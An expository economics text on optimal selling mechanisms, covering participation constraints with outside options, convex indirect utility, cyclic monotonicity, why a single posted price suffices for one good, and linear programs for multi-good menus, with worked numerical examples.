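Pham, Vaze and Chin (2026), in *Differentiable Combinatorial Auction Design*, apply the proportional rule to auctions of airport slots. They train a neural network to set the probability that each airline gets each bundle of slots, together with an expected payment. Collecting that payment as a non-refundable entrance fee would charge some airlines that win no slots, so winners instead pay a fraction of their bid for the bundle they receive, and losers pay zero. In 20,000 simulated cases, the draws reproduced the network's probabilities almost exactly. Pham, Vaze and Chin did not test whether honest bidding remained close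 to optimal under the draws and new charges.

Which version of participation a seller should use depends on the buyer. A risk-neutral buyer with enough cash is indifferent between the versions. Charging on delivery can require the buyer to pay 8 at once instead of 4, which may exceed a tight budget. A risk-averse buyer may dislike either arrangement.

### When staying out is worth more to some types

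The null lottery represents staying out only if staying out is worth zero to every type of buyer, which may not hold when the buyer could go to a rival. Suppose the buyer values a single good at 4 or at 10, with equal probability, and a rival sells the same good for 5. The buyer has to choose between the sellers before any draw. Staying out is then worth 0 to the low type and 10 − 5 = 5 to the high type.

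Without the rival, the seller's best price would be 10, for a revenue of 5. The menu with this price and the null lottery still passes the earlier test, because no type strictly prefers (0, 0). But the high type now gains 0 from the seller and 5 from the rival, so it leaves and the seller earns nothing.

Adding the rival's offer to the test fixes this. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* (Augias and Uhe, 2025) describes the outside options by a default menu M₀, which contains (0, 0) and everything else the buyer could choose instead. By the same proof as before, a mechanism keeps every type exactly when the seller can add all of M₀ to its menu without any type strictly preferring one of the new entries. Here M₀ consists of (0, 0) and (1, 5). The seller can also copy the rival's offer and collect the 5 itself, since the good costs nothing to supply.

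At a price of 5, only the high type buys, and the seller earns 2.5. At a price of 4, both types buy and the seller earns 4, but the high type gets a surplus of 6, which is 1 more than the rival offers. The seller can do better with a menu of two entries, the good for certain at 5 and a 5/6 chance of it at 10/3.

| Type | Good for certain, at 5 | 5/6 chance, at 10/3 | Outside option | Pays the seller |
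|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 10/3 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Compared with a price of 4, the seller earns 1 more from the high type and 2/3 less from the low type, so average revenue rises to 25/6, or about 4.17. A lottery therefore earns more than any posted price, even though there is only one good. Augias and Uhe prove that this can also happen with a continuum of types if the default menu is rich enough.

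The 5/6 follows a pattern in the lotteries they study. The seller's probability is the average, over values from 4 to 10, of the probabilities a buyer would choose from the default menu. A buyer would choose 0 for values between 4 and 5, where the rival's offer is not worth taking, and 1 for values between 5 and 10, where it is.

Since Lewis and Sappington's work in 1989, economists have studied problems in which the value of staying out depends on the buyer's type. Jullien (2000), in *Participation constraints in adverse selection models*, characterised the best contract for these problems. Under that contract, types in the middle may gain nothing over their outside option, or the seller may not serve them at all.

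An example with three types shows both outcomes. Suppose the buyer's value is 8, 9 or 10, with equal probability, and only type 9 has a personal voucher to buy the good from a rival for 4. Type 9's outside option is then worth 5, and the others' are worth 0. The most the seller can earn while keeping all three types is 4, by charging a price of 4. The types then gain 4, 5 and 6, and only the middle type is indifferent between staying and leaving. If the seller charges 8 instead, type 9 leaves and the other two pay 8 each, so the seller earns 16/3 on average, or about 5.33, which is more than the seller can earn by keeping all three.

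The voucher does not come from a menu open to everyone, since type 10 would also use it if it could. Jullien's "homogeneity" condition rules this out by requiring that some incentive compatible mechanism could produce the outside options. By the taxation principle, a menu could then produce them too, so a seller can always match them by copying that menu. Without homogeneity, matching one type's outside option may mean cutting the price for every other type, as it does here.

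To find the best contract, Jullien attached a weight to each type's participation constraint. The weight measures how much the seller would gain if that type's outside option became slightly worse, and it can be positive only if the type is indifferent between participating and taking its outside option. The weights sum to one, because the seller could raise every price by a dollar if every outside option became a dollar worse. In the ordinary problem, with a lowest type and an outside option of zero, all the weight can go on the lowest type, which is why checking that type was enough. In the example with values 4 and 10, the weights are 5/6 on the low type and 1/6 on the high type. If the rival cuts its price from 5 to 4, the high type's outside option improves by 1, and the seller's best revenue falls by 1/6, from 25/6 to 4. *Participation constraints in discontinuous adverse selection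 models* (Martimort and Stole, 2022) extended Jullien's method to sellers whose costs or profits jump.

With any number of goods, one can add the default menu and look for a type that strictly prefers one of its entries. Finding the most profitable menu is much harder. Augias and Uhe solve it for one good and consider the general case with several goods out of reach. They name one exception, Rochet and Choné (1998), who allowed a single outside option besides the null lottery.

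## Checking a mechanism through the buyer's utility function

A seller can test a mechanism for profitable lies by comparing every type with every other. The buyer's indirect utility holds the same information in a single function, which is often easier to test. For a menu M, it is the most that type v can gain:

u(v) = max of q·v − p over all entries (q, p) in M.

For the earlier menu with types A = (1, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (3, 3),

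u(v) = max{0, v₁/2 − 1/2, v₂ − 2, v₁ + v₂ − 5}.

### From a menu to a convex function

The utility from a single entry, q·v − p, is a straight line in v if there is one good and a plane if there are two. Its slopes are the probabilities q, and its height at v = 0 is −p. At each v, u(v) is the height of the highest line or plane.

A maximum of planes is always convex, so a type halfway between v and w gets at most the average of u(v) and u(w). This is because the halfway type's utility from its favourite entry is the average of what v and w would get from that entry, and v and w may each prefer another entry. The same argument works for any other weighted average of two types.

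The slope of u at v is the lottery that v receives. If v takes the entry (q, p), another type w could take it too and would get q·w − p, which equals u(v) + q·(w − v). Therefore

u(w) ≥ u(v) + q·(w − v) for every type w.

A vector q that satisfies this slope inequality is a subgradient of u at v. Where u is smooth, the only subgradient is the ordinary gradient. A buyer with a 50% chance of getting good 1 gains half a cent when good 1 becomes worth a cent more to them. Since u(v) = q·v − p, the payment is

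p(v) = q(v)·v − u(v).

At a kink, u has several subgradients and the buyer has several equally good choices from the menu. All three types in the example are at kinks. For C, the subgradients (½, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) give payments of 0.5, 2 and 5. Hart and Reny show that u still determines the payment if ties are broken in the seller's favour. The payment is then the rate at which u(tv) rises as t increases from 1, minus u(v). For C, u(3t, 3t) = 6t − 5 when t is slightly above 1, so the rate is 6 and the payment is 6 − 1 = 5. The same calculation gives 0.5 for A and 2 for B.

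Revenue therefore depends only on u, and choosing a menu amounts to choosing a convex function. If the types have a probability density, kinks in u have probability zero, so Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, write the seller's problem in terms of u and its gradient alone, with payment v·∇u(v) − u(v).

With finitely many types, the seller needs to know u near each type as well as at the type itself. If the seller removes the half chance of good 1 from the example menu, A, B and C still get utilities of 0, 0 and 1. But A now buys nothing, and revenue falls from 2.5 to 7/3. The difference appears only in the slope of u just above A.

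### From a convex function to a menu

Conversely, any convex function u comes from a menu with a null lottery if u is never negative and has a subgradient in the allowed set at every type. To build the menu, choose such a subgradient q(v) for each type and set p(v) = q(v)·v − u(v). The slope inequality then becomes

u(w) ≥ q(v)·w − p(v),

so type w does at least as well by telling the truth as by claiming to be v. Since u is never negative, the seller can add the null lottery without any type strictly preferring it.

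For an additive buyer, the condition on slopes means that u rises by between zero and one dollar when the value of one good rises by a dollar. For a unit-demand buyer, u must also rise by at most a dollar when every value rises by a dollar at once. The function in the running example fails the second condition because its slopes are (1, 1) where the buyer takes the bundle.

Convexity is a separate requirement. Suppose both values lie between 0 and 1, and u(v) = v₁v₂. This function is never negative, and its slopes, (v₂, v₁), are valid probabilities. But it is not convex, because it equals 0 at types (1, 0) and (0, 1) and ¼ at the type halfway between them. The corresponding mechanism gives good 2 to type (1, 0) and good 1 to type (0, 1), both for free. Each of these types values the good it gets at 0 and would gain by claiming to be the other.

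The same mathematics applies to scoring rules, which pay a forecaster according to the probabilities they stated and what then happened. The forecaster's expected score from a given report is linear in their true beliefs, just as the buyer's utility from a given menu entry is linear in the buyer's values. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) treats scoring rules and one-buyer mechanisms together.

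### When the prices are unknown

A seller may know which lottery each type should receive without knowing whether any prices would make the buyer report honestly. Jean-Charles Rochet showed in *A necessary and sufficient condition for rationalizability in a quasilinear context* (1987) that such prices exist exactly when the allocation rule is cyclically monotone.

Arrange some types t₁, t₂, …, tₙ in a circle, so that tₙ₊₁ means t₁. Each type must have no reason to claim to be the next:

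q(tᵢ)·tᵢ − p(tᵢ) ≥ q(tᵢ₊₁)·tᵢ − p(tᵢ₊₁).

When these n inequalities are added, every price appears once on each side and cancels. This leaves

q(t₁)·t₁ + … + q(tₙ)·tₙ ≥ q(t₂)·t₁ + q(t₃)·t₂ + … + q(t₁)·tₙ.

A rule is cyclically monotone if, for every cycle of types, the total value that the types place on their lotteries does not rise when each type takes the next one's lottery. Any reshuffling of lotteries breaks up into cycles, so no reshuffling can raise the total either.

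The allocation in the running example passes. The table shows how much each type values each lottery, before paying.

| Type | A's lottery (½, 0) | B's lottery (0, 1) | C's lottery (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B = (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| C = (3, 3) | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |

The types value their own lotteries at 0.5 + 2 + 6 = 8.5 in total. The three ways of swapping two types' lotteries give totals of 6, 4.5 and 5.5, and the two ways of assigning every type another type's lottery give 3.5 and 4.

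The following rule for three goods fails.

| Type | Value of good 1 | Value of good 2 | Value of good 3 | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 3 | 0 | Good 1 |
| Y | 0 | 2 | 3 | Good 2 |
| Z | 3 | 0 | 2 | Good 3 |

The types value their own goods at 6 in total, but they would value the goods at 9 in total if X took good 2, Y took good 3 and Z took good 1. X will switch to good 2 unless it costs at least 1 more than good 1. Similarly, Y will switch to good 3 unless it costs at least 1 more than good 2, and Z will switch to good 1 unless it costs at least 1 more than good 3. No prices meet all three conditions, but if there are only two types, whichever two they are, some prices keep both from switching. With only X and Y, for example, good 2 can cost anywhere from 1 to 2 more than good 1.

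For lotteries and additive values, the result follows from R. Tyrrell Rockafellar's 1966 theorem. *60 years of cyclic monotonicity* (2023) states the theorem for general sets. If a set of pairs, here types with their lotteries, is cyclically monotone, then some convex function has each lottery as a subgradient at its type. Rochet (2024), in *Multidimensional Screening After 37 years*, describes the 1987 result as an extension to buyers who may value the goods in any way, as long as their utility is that value minus the price.

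### Finding prices that work

Cyclic monotonicity guarantees that prices exist, but the seller still has to find them. Carlier, Dupuis and colleagues (2024), in *A General Solution to the Quasi Linear Screening Problem*, give a procedure that does this and also detects failure, without listing any cycles. Start by setting every type's utility to zero. In each round, replace u(v) by the highest value, over all types w including v itself, of

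u(w) + q(w)·(v − w).

This is the utility type v would get by claiming to be type w, if w currently gets u(w). With N types, the utilities stop changing after at most N − 1 rounds if prices exist.

In the running example, A and B stay at 0. C would gain (2, 3)·(½, 0) = 1 by claiming to be A, and (3, 1)·(0, 1) = 1 by claiming to be B, so its utility rises to 1. Nothing changes in the next round. The payments are therefore 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 for A, 2 − 0 = 2 for B and 6 − 1 = 5 for C, as on the original menu. For X, Y and Z, every utility rises by 1 in every round. A change in round N, here the third, proves that no prices work.

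The procedure stops because each round allows one more step in a chain of lies, in which v claims to be w, who could claim to be another type, and so on. With N types, a chain of N steps must visit some type twice. If the rule is cyclically monotone, the loop between the two visits gains nothing, so a shorter chain does at least as well. *Combinatorial Auctions with Interdependent Valuations* (2019) represents the same idea as a graph in which each type is a point, each lie is an arrow, and the arrow's length is the value the buyer loses by telling that lie. Prices exist exactly when no loop has a negative total length.

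The procedure finds the smallest utilities that make honesty optimal and keep every type willing to take part. The corresponding payments are therefore the highest the allocation permits, for every type at once. These payments depend on which types are possible but not on how likely each type is.

### When checking pairs is enough

For a cycle of two types, cyclic monotonicity reduces to

(q(v) − q(w))·(v − w) ≥ 0.

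A rule that satisfies this for every pair is weakly monotone. With one good, weak monotonicity means that a higher value never brings a lower probability, and it guarantees that prices exist. Rochet and Stole explain in *The Economics of Multidimensional Screening* that with one dimension of private information and finitely many types, the seller only has to make sure that no type gains by claiming to be the next one up or down. This holds under the single-crossing condition, which requires higher types to value extra quantity more, and which the utility qv − p satisfies.

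With several goods, checking pairs is enough if the rule uses finitely many lotteries and the set of types is convex, meaning it contains every type between any two of its members. Rochet credits this result to Saks and Yu (2005). *Convex Choice* (2024) proves it by using a theorem by Berger and colleagues to reduce the problem to line segments. Along a segment, the difference in value between two lotteries either never falls or never rises, so the problem resembles the one with a single good.

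Neither condition is dispensable. The rule for X, Y and Z uses three lotteries and passes every pairwise check, but three isolated types do not form a convex set. Suppose the seller fills in the triangle between them, and gives a type that is a weighted average of X, Y and Z each good with probability equal to the corresponding weight. The set of types is now convex, but the rule uses infinitely many lotteries. If the weights of two types differ by a, b and c, which sum to zero, the pairwise test gives

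2(a² + b² + c²) + 3(ab + bc + ca) = ½(a² + b² + c²) ≥ 0.

Every pair passes, but X, Y and Z still form a cycle that fails.

### Pricing every lottery

The earlier test for the lowest harmless price of good 1 works for any lottery. Type v strictly prefers a new entry (q, p) to its current choice if p is less than q·v − u(v), so the lowest harmless price is

T(q) = max over types v of q·v − u(v).

In the running example, u is 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C, so

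T(q) = max{q₁, 2q₂, 3q₁ + 3q₂ − 1}.

| Lottery | q·v − u(v) for A | For B | For C | T(q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Half a chance of good 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good 1 alone | 1 | 0 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Good 2 alone | 0 | 2 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Half a chance of each good | 0.5 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 | 2 |
| Both goods | 1 | 2 | 6 − 1 = 5 | 5 |

T keeps the original prices of the four entries already on the menu and adds good 1 alone at a price of 2. It is a full nonlinear tariff, meaning that it sets a price for every combination of probabilities, not necessarily in proportion to them. If q₁ measures kilos of coffee, the first half kilo costs 0.5 and the second costs 1.5.

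The tariff T is convex in q because it is also a maximum of planes. Hart and Reny consider this natural, since a risk-neutral buyer can toss a coin between two entries and pay the average of their prices, and so would not pay more than that average for the same probabilities. T is called the convex conjugate of u. Applying the same operation to T recovers the utility of every possible type, as the maximum of q·v − T(q) over all lotteries. *When is multidimensional screening a convex program?* (2009) uses a version of this operation for more general preferences, and finds that a seller loses no profit by considering only price lists of this form.

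The maximum in T must include every type that might turn up, or posting the tariff may lose the seller money. A price of 2 for good 1 alone would draw the earlier buyer with values (10, 0) away from the bundle. Posting the tariff can also help the seller. A buyer with values (4, 1) would have paid 0.5 for a one-half chance of getting good 1, and now pays 2 to get it for certain.

### Auditing a proposed mechanism

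A seller can combine these results to check a mechanism that someone else has designed.

1. Compute u(v) = q(v)·v − p(v) for every type, and check that it is never negative.
2. Check that every q(v) is in the allowed set and satisfies the slope inequality at v. If u has a formula and the set of types is convex, check instead that u is convex and that q(v) is a subgradient.
3. If the slope inequality fails, find out whether the allocation or the prices are at fault by running the procedure of Carlier and colleagues. It either returns prices that work or shows that there are none.
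4. Remove every menu entry that no type picks.

Suppose a proposal gives A, B and C their usual lotteries but charges C 5.5 for the bundle. Their utilities are then 0, 0 and 0.5. The slope inequality at A requires C's utility to be at least 0 + (½, 0)·(2, 3) = 1, so the proposal fails because C would claim to be A. The allocation can still be implemented, and the procedure restores C's price of 5.

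Step 3 has a quick test when the rule is smooth and the set of types is convex. If q is the gradient of some u, the probability of good 1 must change with v₂ at the same rate as the probability of good 2 changes with v₁. Suppose both values lie between 0 and 1, and a seller gives good 1 with probability v₁ and good 2 with probability (v₁ + v₂)/2. Every pair of types passes the pairwise test, but q is not the gradient of any u, because the probability of good 2 rises with v₁ while the probability of good 1 does not depend on v₂.

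Adding up the slopes of u along two routes from (0, 0) to (1, 1) reveals the contradiction. If v₁ rises first, utility increases by ½ and then by ¾, or 1.25 in total. If v₂ rises first, it increases by ¼ and then by ½, or 0.75 in total. Since u(1, 1) can't have two values, no prices support this rule. If good 1 also has probability (v₁ + v₂)/2, each good's probability responds equally to the buyer's value for the other good. Utility is then (v₁ + v₂)²/4, which is convex, and the payment q·v − u equals the same amount.

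A valid mechanism can charge a buyer less when the buyer's values rise. Convexity implies only that a buyer who values one good more, with the other values unchanged, is at least as likely to get that good. Hart and Reny give a menu that prices good 1 at 1, good 2 at 2 and both together at 4. A buyer with values (1, 7/3) buys good 2 and pays 2. If the first value rises to 2, the buyer switches to good 1 and pays 1.

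For step 4, the seller can compare each price with T(q). If the price is higher, no possible type picks the entry, so removing it changes nothing. If the price equals T(q), at least one type is indifferent between the entry and its current choice, and the seller can remove the entry as long as no type takes it. Suppose the list for A, B and C also contains good 1 alone at 2.5 and a half chance of each good at 3. T is 2 for both entries, which is below their prices, so the seller can remove them.

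Only the second removal is safe for every possible buyer type. A buyer with values (5, 0) would gain 2.5 from good 1 alone, compared with 2 from the best remaining entry. But no buyer would pick a half chance of each good at 3, because tossing a coin between the bundle and nothing gives the same probabilities at an average price of 2.5. In general, an entry is redundant for every possible type if some random mix of the other entries gives at least as high a probability of each good and its average price is no higher. A buyer's utility from a mix is an average of the utilities from its parts, so at least one part is as good as the mix, and therefore as good as the redundant entry.

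## One good: why a single posted price is enough

With one good, the indirect utility u is a convex function of a single number v, so its slope q(v), the probability that the buyer gets the good, never falls as v rises. Every menu is therefore equivalent to a posted price that the seller draws at random. On average, a random price earns no more than the best price it could take, so the seller can do as well by posting that single price.

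Consider the menu {(½, 1), (1, 4)}, which offers a 50% chance of the good for 1 and the good for certain for 4. The buyer's utility is

u(v) = max{0, v/2 − 1, v − 4}.

The buyer switches from buying nothing to buying the half chance at v = 2, and from the half chance to getting the good for certain at v = 6. Suppose the seller instead tosses a coin to decide whether to post a price of 2 or 6.

| Buyer's value | Choice from the menu | Payment on the menu | Payment at price 2 | Payment at price 6 | Average over the coin toss |
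|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From 2 up to 6 | Half chance | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 or more | Good for certain | 4 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Each type pays the same on average, and gets the good with the same probability, under the menu as under a random price that is equally likely to be 2 or 6. If values are uniform on [0, 10], the menu earns 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.0. A price of 2 sells to 80% of buyers and earns 1.6, while a price of 6 sells to 40% and earns 2.4. The menu earns the average of the two, so the seller would do better to charge 6 every time. The best price is 5, which maximises p(1 − p/10) and earns 2.5.

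### Reading any menu as a random price

The same construction works for every menu because q(v), like the distribution function of a random number, never decreases and stays between 0 and 1. The seller draws a random price P that is at most v with probability q(v). If q never reaches 1, the remaining probability is assigned to a price above any buyer's value. A buyer of value v accepts whenever P ≤ v, and so gets the good with probability q(v), as on the menu.

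The payments also agree. When v rises by a cent, the buyer's average gain from the random price rises by a cent times the probability of buying, which is q(v). The average gain therefore has the same slope as u. Both are zero at v = 0, provided the seller does not pay buyers to take part, so they are equal everywhere:

E[max{v − P, 0}] = ∫₀ᵛ q(x) dx = u(v).

The expected payment is q(v)·v − u(v) in both cases. *Stable Mechanisms* (2026) states that for every incentive compatible and individually rational mechanism for one good, some random posted price gives each type the same probability of getting the good and the same expected payment.

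For a finite menu, the seller can calculate the prices by removing the entries that no type would pick, listing the rest in order of probability, and starting from the null lottery. Each step from (q, p) to the next entry (q′, p′) gives a price of (p′ − p)/(q′ − q), posted with probability q′ − q. For example, the haggling in the first section had the menu {(½, 3), (1, 10)}, so it is equivalent to posting $6 or $14 with equal probability. Whatever the distribution of values, one of those two prices earns at least as much as the haggling.

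### The best price and the types worth serving

Therefore, no mechanism earns more than the maximum of p·Pr(v ≥ p) over all prices p. The argument holds for any distribution of v.

A random price can tie with the best single price, but it can never be the only optimum. In *Approximate Revenue Maximization with Multiple Items*, Hart and Nisan (2012) use a buyer who values the good at 1 or 2 with equal probability. Prices of 1 and 2 both earn 1 on average, so any random choice between them does too. In *Extreme Points in Multi-Dimensional Screening*, Lahr and Niemeyer (2025) state more generally that only posted prices can be uniquely optimal mechanisms for selling one good.

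The random price also explains why higher values never hurt a seller with one good. A buyer with a higher value accepts every price that a buyer with a lower value accepts, and perhaps some higher ones, so the expected payment cannot fall as the value rises. Hart and Reny derive this directly from the incentive constraints and conclude that the maximum revenue cannot fall either.

Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, found the best price by a different route, which shows how much each type contributes. Let F be the distribution function of v and f its density. If the seller sells slightly more often to types near v, those types can pay v for the extra chance, which brings in v·f(v). But every higher type could claim to be v, so the seller has to leave each of them the same extra chance's worth of utility, at a cost proportional to 1 − F(v). Revenue is therefore

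∫ q(v)·[v·f(v) − (1 − F(v))] dv.

For values uniform on [0, 10], the bracket is (2v − 10)/10, which is negative below 5 and positive above it. The best q is therefore 0 below 5 and 1 above it, which is a posted price of 5. The menu {(½, 1), (1, 4)} earns less because it sells with probability ½ to buyers with values between 2 and 6. Selling to those below 5 reduces revenue, and always selling to those above 5 would increase it.

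For other distributions the bracket can change sign many times, and setting q to 1 wherever it is positive might make q fall as v rises. Riley and Zeckhauser avoid this by changing q by the same amount across a whole step. Suppose buyers between 2 and 6 get the good with probability h instead of ½. The menu becomes {(h, 2h), (1, 6 − 4h)} and earns 2.4 − 0.8h. This is linear in h, so it is highest at one end, here h = 0, where the middle entry disappears. If revenue had increased with h, the seller would have raised h to 1, merging the middle entry with the top one. Repeating this leaves a single step from 0 to 1.

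### Extreme points

The straight line in h illustrates a method that economists use for many design problems. Averaging two mechanisms gives each type the average of its two probabilities and charges it the average of its two prices. The result is still incentive compatible and individually rational, because averaging preserves both sets of inequalities, and its revenue is the average of the two revenues. The set of mechanisms is therefore convex, and revenue is linear on it.

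An extreme point of a convex set is a member that is not the average of two different members. The extreme points of a polygon are its corners. A linear function on a polygon always reaches its maximum at some corner, though other points may tie, because from any point that is not a corner one can move in two opposite directions along a line, and the function cannot fall in both. Manelli and Vincent (2004), in *Multidimensional Mechanism Design*, use the same approach for the seller's problem. Some optimal mechanism is an extreme point, so the seller needs to consider only extreme points.

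With one good, the extreme points are the posted prices, including a price so high that nobody buys. A posted price gives each type the good with probability 0 or 1. Two probabilities can average to 0 or 1 only if both equal that value, so a posted price is not the average of two different mechanisms. A menu that gives some types an intermediate probability is a mixture of posted prices, by the random-price construction. With a continuum of types, the mixture may include infinitely many prices. *The Simplicity of Optimal Dynamic Mechanisms* (2024) handles this by treating every nondecreasing q as a limit of finite mixtures of single steps.

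### One extra constraint can require two prices

With a further linear constraint, the best mechanism may be a mixture of two posted prices. The constraint cuts the set of mechanisms as a straight line cuts a polygon, creating new corners where it crosses an edge. Each point on an edge is a mixture of the two old corners at its ends, which are posted prices.

Suppose a shop has 100 customers but only 60 units, so the average probability of sale is at most 0.6. Twenty customers value the good at 10 and eighty value it at 4.

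| Policy | Units sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Price 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Price 4, serving 60 customers at random | 60 | 240 |
| Price 4 or 10 for each customer, with equal probability | 60 on average | 300 |

The two-price policy corresponds to the menu {(½, 2), (1, 7)}. The shop can also carry it out without lotteries by selling 50 units at 4, first come, first served, and the remaining 10 at 10. If customers arrive in random order, about 10 high-value customers and 40 of the others get the cheaper units, and the remaining high-value customers pay 10.

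Wilson (1988), in *On the Optimal Pricing Policy of a Monopolist*, found that a firm that rations in this way never needs more than two prices. One price is enough if each additional sale adds less revenue than the one before, as it does with uniform values, or if every unit costs the same to make. Lahr and Niemeyer cite Winkler's general result that, with k linear constraints, each new extreme point is a mixture of at most k + 1 old ones. A single posted price remains optimal when a constraint does not bind, as *The Simplicity of Optimal Dynamic Mechanisms* shows for a seller with limited stock.

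The same reasoning explains why a lottery beat every posted price in the earlier example with a rival seller and a buyer who values the good at 4 or 10. The seller had to leave the high type a gain of at least 5, which is one linear constraint. The best menu, {(5/6, 10/3), (1, 5)}, is equivalent to posting a price of 4 with probability 5/6 and 10 with probability 1/6.

This example also contradicts a footnote in which Riley and Zeckhauser state that a single price remains optimal when the seller must leave the buyer some minimum average gain. If the minimum is 2.5, the menu just described meets it, since the two types gain 0 and 5. That menu earns 25/6, or about 4.17, while the best single price that meets the minimum is 4, which earns 4. They assume a smooth distribution, but spreading each value over a very narrow range would barely change these figures.

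### Three routes to the result

Economists usually credit the result to Nancy Stokey (1979), Roger Myerson (1981), and Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), who started from different problems.

Stokey asked whether a monopolist should start with a high price and cut it later. According to *Intertemporal Price Discrimination with Stochastic Values*, Stokey found that a seller who can commit to all its prices in advance should keep the monopoly price forever and make every sale at the first moment. If the buyer and seller discount the future at the same rate, waiting works like a lottery. For example, if the seller charges 4 today and 2 at a later date when a dollar is worth half as much, waiting gives the buyer ½(v − 2) in today's dollars, the same as the entry (½, 1). With uniform values, this price cut earns 2.0, compared with 2.5 from a constant price of 5.

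Myerson studied auctions in which risk-neutral bidders have independent private values, and selling to one buyer is the special case with a single bidder. Hart and Nisan point out that with several bidders, the best posted price becomes the reserve price in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid or the reserve, whichever is higher.

Riley and Zeckhauser considered risk-neutral buyers who enter a shop one at a time, and a seller who can commit to any bargaining strategy and announce it to each buyer. They assumed that haggling takes up none of the buyers' time. The seller does best by quoting each buyer one firm price, which depends on the chance of selling to someone else. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and each new buyer costs 0.01 to attract, the price is 0.5 for the last buyer and close to 0.9 when many buyers remain.

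They also found that firm prices may not be optimal if the seller can return to earlier buyers. In one example with two buyers, the best pair of firm prices earns 44/64. The seller earns 47/64 by asking the first buyer for 7/8, then the second for 3/4, then the first again for 1/2. The first buyer accepts a high price for fear that the second will take the good, a threat the seller can't make with only one buyer.

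### What the result assumes

The proof assumes that the buyer's utility is linear in the probability and the price. Suppose instead that a risk-averse buyer values the good at 4 or 10 with equal probability, and values any gain at its square root. The seller asks for 8.5 and, if the buyer refuses, offers the good for 4 with probability ½. The high type gets √1.5 ≈ 1.22 by accepting and ½√6 ≈ 1.22 by refusing, and so accepts. Revenue is ½ × 8.5 + ½ × 2 = 5.25, while the best posted price, 10, earns 5. A risk-neutral high type would accept at most 7, and revenue would be 4.5. *Possibly Final Offers* studies strategies of this kind and finds that they cannot benefit the seller when buyers are risk neutral.

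The result that a single posted price is enough also requires that the buyer can pay that price, because a limit on payments changes the set of extreme points, as *Collective Upkeep* (2024) shows.

The cost of supply matters when q stands for quality. A constant cost per unit of quality changes only the best price, but if the cost rises faster than quality, a product line can earn more than a single version. Suppose values are uniform on [0, 10] and quality q costs 5q². The seller then maximises (2v − 10)q − 5q² for each type. This gives q = (v − 5)/5 for every v above 5, so each of these types gets its own version. Average profit is about 0.83, compared with 0.74 from the best single version. Lahr and colleagues note that such costs would lead even competing firms to offer several qualities, so the variety does not come from monopoly alone. Such costs do not always make a product line worthwhile,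 and *When is Inducing Self-Selection Sub-optimal for a Monopolist* gives the exact conditions for two types of buyer.

### The step that fails with two goods

Stokey's advice against price discrimination over time can fail when the seller has two products. Rochet and Thanassoulis show in *Intertemporal price discrimination with two products* that a seller may earn most by letting the buyer choose between getting both products now and getting one now and the other later.

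With two goods, not every menu is an average of menus without randomness, so the one-good argument fails, even though revenue is still linear and an average of menus still cannot earn more than the best of them. With one good, the types who get the good with probability at least t are exactly those above a cutoff, and a posted price at that cutoff sells to all of them. With two goods, types no longer lie on a line, and the prices needed to sell to one group can leave another group with too much utility.

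With two goods, a menu of lotteries is not always equivalent to a random choice among menus without lotteries, as the earlier three-type menu shows. In that menu, A = (1, 0) gets a half chance of good 1, B = (0, 2) gets good 2 for 2, and C = (3, 3) gets both goods for 5. Suppose this menu were equivalent to such a random choice. B would buy good 2 in every draw, so its price would be at most 2, and C could gain at least 1 by buying it. A would buy good 1 in half of the draws, at a price of at most 1, and in those draws C could gain at least 2. C's average gain would then be at least 1.5, but C gains only 1 from the actual menu.

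## Computing the best menu from a list of types or from samples

A seller who can list the possible types and their probabilities can find the best menu by solving a linear program, which means maximising a weighted sum of variables subject to inequalities between other weighted sums of the same variables. Standard software can solve linear programs with many thousands of variables. The method fails when the list of types is too long to write down, or when the seller has only a sample of past buyers.

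### The linear program

Let the types be t₁, …, tₙ, with probabilities f₁, …, fₙ. The variables are the k probabilities in each lottery q(tᵢ) and the price p(tᵢ), or n(k + 1) numbers in total. The seller maximises the expected payment

f₁p(t₁) + … + fₙp(tₙ)

subject to three sets of constraints:

- q(tᵢ)·tᵢ − p(tᵢ) ≥ q(tⱼ)·tᵢ − p(tⱼ) whenever tᵢ and tⱼ are different types, which makes n(n − 1) incentive constraints.
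- q(tᵢ)·tᵢ − p(tᵢ) ≥ 0 for every type, which makes n participation constraints.
- Every probability lies between 0 and 1. For a unit-demand buyer, the probabilities in each lottery also sum to at most 1.

The constraints are linear because they multiply the probabilities by the buyer's values, which are known numbers. The lotteries in the solution, together with the null lottery, form the best menu, so this menu never needs more entries than there are types.

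*Pricing Randomized Allocations* (Briest, Chawla and colleagues, 2009) uses this program to show that a computer can find the best menu for a unit-demand buyer in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the list. Finding the best item prices is much harder. Briest had shown earlier that, under a plausible assumption about another hard problem, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best revenue from item prices. Allowing lotteries makes the problem easier because the program then searches a convex set. Item pricings do not form a convex set, since the average of two of them usually allocates goods at random.

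The program also relies on the buyer taking only one entry. Briest and colleagues prove that if the buyer may take several entries and receive an independent draw from each, the best menu becomes as hard to approximate as the best item prices.

### The best menu for the three types

The running example has three equally likely types, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 2) and C = (3, 3). Its program has nine variables, six incentive constraints and three participation constraints, so it is small enough to solve by hand.

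Suppose A gets good 1 with probability a, and B gets good 2 with probability b. Neither gets the other good, because they value it at zero and adding it would only make their lotteries more attractive to C. C gets both goods. The seller charges A and B the full values of their lotteries, a and 2b, because lower prices would bring in less from them and make imitating them more tempting to C.

C would gain 3a − a = 2a by claiming to be A, and 3b − 2b = b by claiming to be B. The seller must leave C at least the larger of these gains, so C pays 6 − max(2a, b). The three payments add up to

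a + 2b + 6 − max(2a, b).

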